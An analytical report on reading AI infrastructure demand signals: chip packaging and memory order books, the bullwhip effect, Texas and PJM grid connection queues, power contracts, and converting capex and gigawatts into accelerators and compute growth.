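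Some customers are already using other packaging suppliers. The later analysts expect TSMC's packaging rivals, chiefly ASE and Amkor, to have capacity equivalent to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028, and Intel another 40,000 to 45,000. TSMC's figures alone will therefore understate the industry's growth. Counting wafers can also overstate the number of accelerators, because the packages are getting larger. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (2026), today's largest packages hold up to 12 HBM stacks, and those planned for 2029 hold up to 24. By area, a wafer has room for at most 14 of today's largest interposers but only five of those planned for 2028.

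Packaging is only one limit on chip supply. *TSMC sees 70% annual growth in 2nm capacity through 2028* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports the company's forecast for its most advanced processor wafers. That rate is close to the growth Nvidia forecasts for itself.

TSMC's equipment plans have changed even faster. Cliff Hou, one of its senior operations managers, said that by July 2026 the company's expected equipment needs had reached 1.9 times its original estimate, and that TSMC had never seen demand increase so much or change so often. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC also accepted existing prices for this year's tools instead of bargaining for discounts, apparently because it cares more about getting them quickly.

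This surprised a well-informed company, which makes it better evidence than another record quarter. But tool orders exaggerate changes in demand, because a factory buys most of its tools to expand. Suppose TSMC can package 100 units and had planned to reach 140 (the numbers are invented). If it now plans to reach 176, it needs tools for 76 extra units instead of 40, which is 1.9 times as many, although its planned capacity has risen by only 26%. Chen also reported in July that toolmakers were still waiting for TSMC to decide how to divide its orders among them, so part of the increase was a forecast.

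### What SK hynix means by "sold out"

SK hynix, the world's second-largest memory maker, told investors in October 2026 that its HBM and ordinary memory (DRAM) were effectively sold out through 2029. It counted both the volumes in its signed long-term agreements and the demand it was still discussing with customers, Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reported. The signed agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. SK hynix considers the demand still under discussion highly likely to become orders because it reflects customers' actual purchasing plans, but the customers can still change their minds.

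A reader can discount the unsigned volume by assuming that only part of it will become orders. If signed agreements covered 55% of capacity in 2028 and half of the remaining volume became orders, SK hynix would have sold about 78% of its output. If four fifths became orders, it would have sold 91%. The discount matters more for 2029, because no share of signed agreements has been published beyond 2028. Companies also describe their backlogs differently. Micron's chief executive said in September that customers had contracted for more than 75% of the company's output for the next year, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Is Reserving Memory Years Ahead. Here's What That Means for Micron* (2026). This is a smaller claim than "sold out through 2029", but it may be firmer because it refers to contracted volume.

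The contracts run for up to five years and are with 14 major customers, up from 10 a quarter earlier. Their value depends on what happens if a customer wants to leave. 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*, report that SK hynix has obtained deposits and other safeguards to make sure that plans turn into orders and shipments. The customer pays a deposit in advance and usually loses it if it doesn't buy. Another common safeguard is a take-or-pay clause, which requires the customer to pay for a minimum quantity whether or not it takes delivery. A contract may also include a cancellation fee or forbid changes in the last few months before delivery.

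A small deposit gives a seller limited protection. Suppose a customer has agreed to pay $100 for a unit of memory and has put down $10. If the market price falls to $85, the customer can give up the deposit and buy elsewhere for a total of $95. Once the price has fallen by more than 10%, a 10% deposit therefore gives the customer no financial reason to stay, unless the seller can sue for the rest. SK hynix reduces this risk by letting contract prices follow the market within an agreed range. This protects its sales volumes better than its revenue, because customers have less reason to leave in a slump but pay less if they stay.

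SK hynix also says that customers are requesting more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. They might need that much, but requests would also be that high if each customer needed only its share of the supply and asked for double. A better sign of real scarcity is that some customers want to move from stacks of 12 memory chips to stacks of eight. A customer gains nothing by exaggerating that request, and it would get less memory in each stack.

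### The bullwhip effect

Customers have good reason to pad their orders when supply is rationed. If a supplier divides its production in proportion to orders, a customer that needs 100 chips and expects to get half of what it requests will order 200. Some customers also order the same chips from two suppliers and plan to cancel the slower order. Once supply catches up, customers drop the extra orders, even though they are using no fewer chips.

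Even when orders are honest, an increase in them grows as it passes up the chain from customers to suppliers of materials. This is called the bullwhip effect, and it happens because each company orders enough both to meet the new demand and to adjust its stock. In the following example, each company keeps one quarter's worth of stock and assumes that next quarter's demand will match this quarter's. Customers have been buying 100 accelerators a quarter, then raise their purchases to 110 and keep them there.

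| Units per quarter | Before | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators that customers buy | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Chip designer's orders for memory | 100 | 120 | 110 |
| Memory maker's orders for materials | 100 | 140 | 100 |
| Materials supplier's production | 100 | 180 | 60 |

In the first quarter the chip designer needs 110 units to replace those it has sold and 10 more to raise its stock from 100 to 110, so it orders 120. The memory maker has to supply those 120 and add 20 to its stock, so it orders enough materials for 140. The materials supplier likewise adds 40 to its stock, so it produces 180. A 10% increase in purchases leads to an 80% increase in production three steps up the supply chain.

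In the second quarter, customers still buy 110, but the designer no longer needs to build up stock and orders only 110. The memory maker now has too much stock and cuts its orders to 100. The materials supplier has 40 units more than it wants and produces only 60. Somebody watching only the materials supplier would conclude that demand had boomed and then collapsed, when customer demand had risen by 10% and stayed there.

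Something like this happened to Cisco, the largest maker of the routers and switches that direct internet traffic. In 2000 parts were scarce and deliveries slow, and some customers placed duplicate orders. Cisco treated much of this as real demand and committed to buying parts months ahead. According to its accounts, inventory rose from about $1.2 billion to $2.5 billion between July 2000 and January 2001, while quarterly sales grew by only 18%. Sales then fell by 30% in the three months to April 2001, and Cisco wrote off $2.25 billion of inventory, nearly half of that quarter's revenue.

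Before the write-off, an investor could have seen inventory growing faster than sales. The order book would not have helped, because the duplicate orders made it look healthier.

### Testing for inflated orders

Customers who pay in advance are less likely to be padding their orders, and on this test the evidence for 2026 is mixed. SK hynix is collecting deposits, and Kress has said that Nvidia might give its suppliers prepayments or other financial help. But Nvidia has also given certain customers with strong credit more time to pay for large purchases, which raised its average collection time from 53 days in October 2025 to 60 days in July 2026. Nvidia also expects about a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028 to come from AI labs that it supports with its own balance sheet. An order that depends on the seller's financial help is weaker evidence of what the customer would risk by itself.

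Cancellation terms matter most when prices are about to change. Nvidia has been honouring old prices on existing orders while its own costs rise, and it plans to charge more from fiscal 2028. That gives customers a reason to order early and keep the order open in case they need it. TSMC's customers have a similar incentive, because it may raise some wafer prices by 5% to 10% in 2027. A jump in orders just before a price rise is very weak evidence of growing demand if customers can cancel cheaply. It is stronger evidence if they can't cancel, though they may only be bringing forward purchases from the following year.

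Nvidia's inventory, unlike Cisco's in 2000, has kept pace with sales. It rose from $19.8 billion in October 2025 to $32 billion in July 2026, but at both dates it was about 1.3 times the quarter's cost of goods sold. This makes it less likely that unsold chips were accumulating at Nvidia. Customers could still be holding unused chips, since an accelerator counts as sold even if it sits in a warehouse waiting for power. Nvidia's claim that its customers got Rubin systems running within a month is some reassurance, but Nvidia has an interest in making it, and the first systems may have gone to the best-prepared customers.

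A supplier that trusts its order book should be willing to spend its own money on new capacity. Part of the current expansion isn't evidence of that trust, because the customer is paying for it. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) reports Nvidia agreements worth almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor, and investments of billions more at SPIL, part of ASE. Those factories are evidence of Nvidia's confidence, which its purchase commitments already showed.

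SK hynix is spending its own money, but cautiously. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company plans to invest at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) in capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025. That is a rise of about a third in a year when its third-quarter revenue more than quadrupled, and the full-year investment is about half of that quarter's operating profit. The company also plans to return roughly 100 trillion won to shareholders, partly from a gain on its stake in another chipmaker. It is bringing forward the construction of new factory buildings, but will open their clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires.

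Some of this caution may be practical, since companies can't get a finished factory by next year however much they spend, and past gluts have hurt memory makers badly. Still, SK hynix examines its customers' finances and supply chains as well as their forecasts before it invests, and it has kept the option of stopping. Its managers evidently expect several more years of strong demand, but they aren't spending as if they expect a takeoff to multiply it.

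## Reading power contracts and grid connection queues

A company that wants a gigawatt of power in 2029 has to start asking for it now, and some grid operators publish these requests. But the largest totals are the least informative, because a request usually costs very little to make.

### From a request to a running data centre

A developer first asks the local utility for a specific amount of power at a given site and date. Engineers study whether the existing lines and power plants can serve the site, and what the utility would have to build if they can't. If the developer decides to go ahead, it signs an agreement and puts down a deposit. The utility then builds lines and a substation while the developer builds the data centre. Finally, the grid operator allows the site to energise, or connect to live power, and consumption rises over months or years as servers arrive.

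The interconnection queue is the list of projects that have asked to connect to the grid. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, publishes an unusually detailed queue. ERCOT (2026) divided the 445.8 gigawatts (GW) in its April queue as follows.

| Stage | GW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Studies under review | 93.7 | 21% |
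| Connection requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energise but not operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |

The share of requests that survive could be higher than 1.3%, because many of the requests are recent. The queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* (2025), so about half of April's total had arrived in the previous five months or so. Almost none of those projects could be running yet, even if developers were certain to build them all. Measuring the survival rate would require following all the requests from a given year until each project had either started up or dropped out.

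Connected sites also use less power than they asked for. By June, ERCOT had approved 8.9 GW to energise, but in its operational figures the sites' individual peaks that month add up to only 4 GW, or 44% of the approved amount. Some sites were still filling with servers, and others had presumably asked for more than they needed.

### Why 474 gigawatts is not a forecast

By June 2026 the Texas queue had reached 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, ERCOT's chief executive told the state senate (Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*). ERCOT's record peak demand is 91.1 GW, set on 22 July 2026. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, about 4.4% of the country's electricity, and would use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours in 2028. If data centres run at half their capacity on average, the top of that range would require about 132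 GW of them, less than a third of what has been requested in Texas alone.

One reason is that joining the queue took little more than an information form, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. A company that wants one site can therefore request power at five and keep whichever connection comes first, just as chip buyers place duplicate orders in a shortage. Other requests come from speculators who have no customer and hope to sell a site with power to someone who does. *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026), an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes both practices as routine and says many of these developers have never run a data centre.

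Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's Public Utility Commission, doesn't believe the total either. He said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*).

Official forecasts still include some of these requests. ERCOT has to base its long-term forecast partly on what utilities report about their large customers, and in April it forecast a peak of 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032. In its announcement, ERCOT warned that the forecast "is not a prediction of what will be built". The long-term forecast for summer 2026, only months away, was about 112 GW, while ERCOT's separate short-term estimate was 90.5 to 98 GW, according to Utility Dive. The actual peak was 91.1 GW, near the bottom of the short-term range, so the long-term forecast was about 23% too high.

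ERCOT had previously reduced the utilities' figures based on past experience. RTO Insider's *ERCOT* (2025) reported an adjusted forecast of 60 GW of extra demand by 2031. The unadjusted forecast a year later implied about 277 GW of extra demand by 2032. Most of the difference comes from what each forecast assumes about unbuilt projects, so comparing the two would provide very little evidence of how much AI demand had grown.

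PJM, which runs the grid for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, has a longer history of overestimating demand. Demand on its grid reached a record 165.6 GW in 2006. PJM forecast growth for years afterwards, but demand in the summer of 2025 was still below that record. In January 2025 PJM forecast that its summer peak would rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, and that data centres would account for 30 GW of the increase. A year later it lowered its forecast for the next few years, partly because it had begun to vet the utilities' data-centre projects more strictly. It is too early to judge the 2030 forecast, but data centres give PJM a better reason to expect growth than it had in the 2010s.

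### When a place in the queue costs money

AEP Ohio, a utility in PJM's territory, offers a cleaner test. It stopped accepting new data centres in central Ohio in 2023, when it had about 30 GW of requests. In July 2025 the state's regulators approved a tariff for new data centres above 25 megawatts (MW). For up to 12 years, these customers must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less. They must also show that they can afford this, and they must pay a fee if they cancel.

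Requests to AEP Ohio fell from 30 GW to about 13 GW within months. The developers behind more than half of the original demand did not find a long contract at that site worthwhile. Some of that demand was probably still real, since a developer that leaves the queue can build in another state or generate its own power. The remaining 13 GW is better evidence than the original 30 GW, but a customer willing to pay for 12 years may just expect an ordinary business to last that long.

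Texas has tried a cheaper filter, Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025 and applies to new users of 75 MW or more. They must show that they control their site and make a financial commitment before ERCOT studies the project, and they must disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas (POWER Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026)). The disclosure rule doesn't cover duplicate requests in other states, such as Ohio. The queue kept growing after the law passed because regulators were still writing many of the law's rules a year later.

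The first large test was Batch Zero, a study in which ERCOT assesses many projects together and divides the available capacity among them for each year from 2028 to 2032. To qualify, a project needed an earlier engineering study, a computer model of how the site would behave during a grid disturbance, and security of $50,000 per megawatt. In June ERCOT expected a little over 100 GW to qualify. By September it had provisionally accepted 362 projects totalling 191.8 GW and excluded 373 totalling more than 300 GW, according to *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026).

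Roughly three fifths of the capacity failed, but nearly twice as much passed as ERCOT had expected. The deposit doesn't seem to have stopped many projects. In July, when ERCOT had checked only the studies and models, about 205 GW was eligible, and 274 GW had already failed for lack of a study.

A deposit of $50,000 per megawatt comes to $50 million for a gigawatt site, roughly a thousandth of the cost of building and equipping it. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) describes a draft rule under which a developer that withdrew would get back 20% of what remained of its deposit after costs, and so might lose $40 million or more. If a grid connection would raise the value of the developer's site by $1 billion (an invented figure), staying in the queue would still make sense with a 4% chance of success. A deposit of this size removes the least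 serious applicants, but the queue still isn't a forecast of what will be built.

Even signed contracts run well ahead of construction. AEP Texas, a sister company of AEP Ohio, has contracts for 41 GW of new load by 2030 that comply with Senate Bill 6, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. Data centres and cryptocurrency miners account for 88% of that load. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield counts only 4.7 GW of data centres under construction in all of Texas, plus 3.4 GW in operation (Life:Powered's *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*). The 4.7 GW is the best guide to what will open in the next year or two, and it is about 1% of the queue.

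### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to ERCOT's grid, covering each project's owners, finances, water use and effects on the neighbourhood. No more could be approved until the audit was complete. In September he also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for these projects.

The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, and its first data-centre permit after the freeze appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project, as Kern reports. By early December, 95% of the projects had answered ERCOT's questions. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December, but governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium of her own (KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026)).

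The research firm BNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data-centre load (Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*), about a tenth of the queue. If fewer sites than expected connect in 2027 or 2028, the cause may be the pause rather than weak demand for AI. ERCOT also planned to hold back its revised long-term forecast until it had settled which projects belong in Batch Zero (ERCOT (2026), in *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation*), so the official numbers will be out of date while the market is changing.

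Some developers can avoid the pause by building in one of the about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's grid. Projects that generate all their own power on site may also be exempt. As more companies do either, ERCOT's queue will include less of the expansion.

### What power contracts commit a buyer to

The most informative contract is usually the utility service agreement, under which the utility agrees to supply a particular site. The minimum bill determines how firm the customer's commitment is. A customer that must pay for 85% of its capacity for 12 years has taken on a large liability before using any power. One that pays only for the power it uses has committed to little beyond the deposit and any construction costs it agreed to cover.

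A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a contract for a power plant's output, typically for 10 to 20 years. The buyer must usually pay even if it never builds the data centre. Many PPAs are purely financial. In these, the plant sells its electricity to the market, and the buyer pays or receives the difference between the market price and the agreed price. McEntush explains that Amazon long used such contracts to match its consumption on paper, while it got its physical connections from utilities. A PPA therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a new data centre is coming, and adding PPAs to utility service agreements would count the same electricity twice.

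Some buyers have tried to take power directly from a neighbouring plant. Amazon bought a campus beside Talen's Susquehanna nuclear plant, but federal regulators rejected a plan to send the campus more power directly. Amazon now pays for delivery like other customers. In Texas, regulators allowed a 760 MW campus beside a gas plant at Freestone on condition that the campus can cut its consumption or switch to backup power within 30 minutes.

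With on-site gas generation, the buyer or its partner has to pay for turbines and a fuel supply, often before the building is finished. That is a serious commitment, though the owner can sell unused turbines during a shortage. NRG, a power company, has proposed a 1.2 GW gas plant in Texas to go with a new data centre (BIC Magazine, *NRG’s 1.2 GW Texas generation project advances through ERCOT’s batch zero process*, 2026). Chevron is building a plant for Microsoft that doesn't use the grid.

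On-site power often costs more than grid power, so a company that chooses it is paying to start sooner. As with premiums for extra chips, this would make sense before a takeoff, but also for an ordinary company with customers waiting. A buyer's willingness to pay a large premium for power in 2027, but not in 2030, would be a stronger sign of an approaching takeoff than its choice of on-site gas generation.

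### Turbine and transformer backlogs

Equipment orders are a useful check on the queues because customers must pay to place them. GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had 83 GW of orders and reservations at the end of 2025, about four years of production at the 20 GW a year it planned to reach in 2026. About half were firm orders, and the rest were slot reservations, which customers buy to hold a place in the factory's schedule before ordering a turbine.

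Not all of this demand comes from AI, since utilities also buy turbines to replace coal plants and GE Vernova sells them worldwide. ERCOT's list of proposed power plants is a more local measure. Gas projects on it grew 28%, from 60.7 GW at the end of February 2026 to 77.6 GW at the end of June, while solar and battery projects shrank slightly. This suggests that developers want round-the-clock power, which data centres need. These are again only requests, and a project like NRG's can appear both on this list and in the queue for new demand.

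A turbine shortage can also reduce the number of plants built. About 35% of the proposed gas projects in a $9 billion Texas fund had withdrawn by late 2025, with turbine shortages among the reasons, according to Energy Central's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. A growing turbine backlog is therefore a sign of both strong demand and slower growth in computing power over the next few years.

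Transformers, which change the voltage between the power line and the site, are even less specific to AI. Solar farms and factories need them, and utilities are replacing old ones. The two-to-four-year wait for large units shows that manufacturers are short of capacity, but not how much of the demand is for data centres. A purchase order for a transformer at a specific site is much better evidence. ERCOT asks a sample of Batch Zero applicants for these orders, along with land agreements, construction contracts and agreements with whoever will use the data centre.

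### From a gigawatt to accelerators

The size of a site in gigawatts gives a rough limit on how many accelerators it can hold. Suppose a site can draw 1 GW, and cooling and electrical losses add 20% to what the computing equipment uses. The equipment then gets

1,000 MW ÷ 1.2 ≈ 830 MW.

If each accelerator needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of processors, networking and storage, the site can hold about 420,000 to 550,000 of them.

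The range fits Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs draws roughly 120 to 140 kW, or 1.7 to 1.9 kW per GPU, excluding equipment outside the rack. The newer Rubin racks also hold 72 GPUs but draw an estimated 190 to 230 kW, or 2.6 to 3.2 kW per GPU. At those rates, a 1 GW site holds only about 260,000 to 315,000 GPUs. Applying the Blackwell range to a site opening in 2027 could overstate the number of chips by half or more, although each Rubin chip does more computation.

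Some new sites with liquid cooling may need only 10% more power than their equipment uses, which would leave about 910 MW of a gigawatt for the equipment. It is often unclear from announcements whether a gigawatt refers to the whole site or just the computing equipment, or whether it includes spare capacity for equipment failures.

The same calculation shows how implausible the Texas queue is. Data centres account for about 427 GW of it, enough for at least 180 million Blackwell-class accelerators. The 2.2 million wafers that customers want TSMC to package in 2027 would yield at most about 30 million of the largest current packages. Equipping those data centres would take six years of that output, even if every package went to Texas.

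### Checking announcements against construction

Satellite images can show whether a promised data centre exists. Epoch AI's analysts look for cleared land, finished roofs and substations, then use the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove. Since almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, this also indicates roughly how much power the site can use. Permits provide a second check, because an application to run generators usually has to list their number and size.

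Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings at the campus it supplies to OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI converts this to 618 MW, or 103 MW per building, according to Kern. Epoch estimates that the last two buildings came online around 1 November, but Oracle hasn't confirmed this. At 103 MW each, all eight would have about 824 MW, though the developer, Crusoe, has described the campus as 1.2 GW.

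Crusoe also said that each building could hold up to 50,000 Blackwell GPUs. At 1.8 kW per GPU, 103 MW would support about 48,000 GPUs if it includes 20% for cooling and losses, or 57,000 if it covers only the computing equipment. The power estimate therefore roughly matches Crusoe's claim, and the 1.2 GW figure would have overstated the number of chips.

Satellite images can't show whether the racks inside are full, or whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. They also tend to miss accelerators installed in existing buildings, and covering more than the largest sites takes a lot of work. Developers could fill some of these gaps. ERCOT has asked more than 400 data-centre projects in Texas for permission to publish their energy and water use, but by 3 December only six had indicated they were willing.

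## Converting spending into computing power and capability

The power supply of a data centre limits how many accelerators it can hold. To estimate that number from a budget in dollars, you also need to know what an accelerator costs, and in 2026 prices have been rising, largely because of memory. Capex can therefore grow faster than the amount of equipment it buys. But each new generation of chips does more work, so computing power can grow faster than capex.

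### Price, quantity and performance

Spending on accelerators is the price of each one multiplied by the number bought, and computing power is that number multiplied by what each one can do. The growth rates are related as follows:

growth in spending ≈ growth in price + growth in quantity

growth in computing power ≈ growth in quantity + growth in performance per accelerator

The sums are accurate for small changes. For large ones, the growth factors have to be multiplied.

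Suppose a company raises its capex by 70%, from $100 billion to $170 billion, and spends 60% of it on servers in both years. The price of an accelerator, including its share of the server, rises by 15%. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on servers | $60 billion | $102 billion | +70% |
| Price per accelerator | $50,000 | $57,500 | +15% |
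| Accelerators bought | 1.20 million | 1.77 million | +48% |
| Performance of each (first year = 1) | 1.0 | 1.5 | +50% |
| Computing power bought | 1.20 million units | 2.66 million units | +122% |

If the whole price increase comes from memory, and each accelerator contained $15,000 of memory in the first year, then memory has become 50% more expensive. The increase costs the company about $13 billion in the second year, almost a third of the extra money it spends on servers. At the old prices, it could have bought 2.04 million accelerators for the same money.

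The company still gets 2.2 times as much new computing power for 1.7 times the money, because each dollar buys about 30% more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives this as the historical rate of improvement and estimates that 70% more spending buys two to three times as much computing capacity. Epoch AI found a similar trend in the largest AI supercomputers. Each year their performance grew 2.5-fold and their hardware costs doubled, so a dollar bought about 25% more.

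Microsoft's April plan for 2026 included $190 billion of spending, of which $25 billion was due to higher component prices. Without those increases, the same equipment would have cost $165 billion. The planned spending was 61% more than the $118 billion Microsoft spent in 2025, but it would buy only about 40% more equipment, assuming the $25 billion is measured against 2025 prices.

Meta raised the midpoint of its 2026 spending guidance by $10 billion in the same month and said component prices caused most of the increase. That leaves less than $5 billion, under 4% of the previous plan, for anything else. The revision was mainly evidence that Meta's suppliers were charging more, rather than that demand was running ahead of expectations.

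Nvidia will reportedly raise its server prices by more than 15% in early 2027, so a customer whose server budget grew by 15% could not buy any more servers of the same kind than before. These price rises partly reflect the same AI demand that already appears in memory makers' order books.

Some of the extra spending on memory does buy better chips, though. High-bandwidth memory made up 63% of the component costs of AI chips in 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That share rises when memory prices rise, but also when designers put more memory beside each processor, which lets the chip run larger models faster. A suitable price index would separate the two effects. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no ready-made index fits even the research budgets of AI labs, where computing prices fall quickly but wages don't.

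### The stock of computing power

Counting the chips directly is better. Epoch AI estimates how many each major designer has sold, using revenue figures, company disclosures and analysts' reports. It then converts the counts to H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia accelerator released in 2022, by comparing each chip's maximum speed with the H100's at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind common in AI. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, and the H20, a weaker chip made for China, as 0.15.

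The conversion matters when buyers are switching to a new generation of chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power shipped doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

The most widely cited result is that global AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. Epoch AI got this by fitting an exponential trend to quarterly chip sales since 2022. But that period includes 2023, when quarterly sales of computing power grew at a rate of about sixfold a year after the release of ChatGPT. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a new estimate, using sales from 2024 onward, of 2.5-fold growth a year, or a doubling every nine months. Over two years, the old rate would multiply quarterly sales by 11 and the new one by about six.

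The newer figure is the better guide to the present. Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant. It may also reflect a lull between chip generations, because the data end in July, before Nvidia had booked any sales of its Rubin chips. Nvidia sold about $20 billion of Rubin systems in the following quarter.

Both trends describe new chips sold rather than the total stock in use. If sales keep growing at a constant rate, the stock eventually grows at that rate too, but the two rates can differ for a while. In 2025 the stock tripled, while the computing power added was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024.

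Chips that have left the factory may still be waiting for installation. Designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of them were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. This uncertainty about how much computing power was in use is much larger than a few months of capex revisions.

The unit is also imperfect. An AI agent working through a long task has to keep a lot of text in memory, so its speed often depends on memory and the links between chips. Using a separate index to measure this, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent index is probably the better measure for estimating how many automated researchers existing chips could run.

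Electrical power, like spending, is an imperfect measure of computing power. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months, while the record for electrical power has doubled every ten. At those rates, computing power per watt at the largest sites grows by about 40% a year.

### What the chips are used for

Frontier labs used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power used by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI. Its central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, about 38% of the 16 million that were probably running. Other uses included choosing advertisements and videos, running open models and serving other cloud customers.

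The labs' own spending is a poor guide to their computing power. Anthropic spent about $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, 2.7 times as much. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2024 it was spending at a rate of $3.6 billion a year and paying about $1.95 per hour for each H100-equivalent. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so it was using

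$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100-equivalents.

The estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.19 million, almost six times as many. Some of the difference comes from cheaper computing and from spending concentrated late in the year. Some may be error, since the 2025 figure relies on a memo in which OpenAI estimated its rival's data-centre capacity. The figure for OpenAI is more reliable because two methods give similar results. Its disclosed power capacity implies 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and its cloud spending implies 1.64 million.

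A lab's computing power can grow faster than the world's if the lab takes a larger share of the total. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025 while the world's tripled. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two labs that together start with 20% of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the total have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Until then, a lab could speed up its research a good deal without any change in total capex. After that, the labs can hardly grow faster than the total, so quadrupling their computing power every year would require total capex to more than double annually, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion.

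A lab divides its computing power among the final training runs that produce its released models, the experiments that come before them, and inference. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing power. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs also took a minority at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to work such as testing ideas at small scale, generating synthetic data and training models that were never released.

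A lab that uses 10% of its research computing for final training runs could triple the size of those runs by moving another 20% of that computing from experiments, so training compute can jump without a jump in spending.

More recent figures for OpenAI, and for Anthropic for all of 2025, come from Epoch AI. Anthropic's half-year figures come from Tom's Hardware, based on Anthropic's prospectus. OpenAI's figures are shares of computing power, while Anthropic's are shares of spending on it.

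| Lab and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least 51% | At most 49% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | About 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | At most 34% |

Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the two half-years, and it said that customers wanted more than it could supply. Despite that shortage, its spending on research, training and internal use grew about fivefold, while its spending on serving paying customers grew only 2.3-fold, partly because each customer became cheaper to serve.

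This choice is better evidence of what a lab expects from further research than its total spending is, because the lab gives up sales when it uses the chips for research. But a lab might do so either because it expects AI to speed up its own research or because it fears a competitor will release a better model. Anthropic's category also includes both experiments and employees' use of Claude, so it doesn't show how much of the research AI was doing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a more direct measure from OpenAI, where researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, recently doubled about every month.

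### Spending and capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led it in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. The highest score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, while growth in hyperscalers' capital spending has sped up, from about 65% in 2025 to nearly 80% in plans for 2026.

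It is tempting to conclude that the money is buying less and less progress. But steady gains from exponentially growing inputs are what scaling laws would suggest. These are patterns, found in many experiments, in which a model's errors shrink by a similar proportion each time its training compute is multiplied by a given factor. If the index behaves in a similar way, then roughly

index = constant + b × log₁₀(training compute × algorithmic efficiency),

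where b is the number of points gained when the product in brackets grows tenfold. Algorithmic efficiency is how far a developer can make a given amount of computing go. The formula is only an approximation, since the index isn't a direct measure of errors.

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four to six. A fivefold increase is 0.7 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. If computing power accounted for all of a gain of 15 points a year, b, the gain per tenfold increase, would be about 21. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled each year, the product of the two would grow 15-fold a year and b would be about 13. In either case, the index rises in a straight line if the inputs grow at constant rates.

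By the same formula, the recent acceleration in capex should have little effect. With 30% more computing per dollar each year, capex growth of 70% multiplies new computing power by 2.21, and growth of 80% multiplies it by 2.34. Even with the higher value of b, the difference adds about half a point a year, much less than the gap between the two leading models. Part of the acceleration also came from higher prices, and most of the chips bought in 2026 will train models that come out later.

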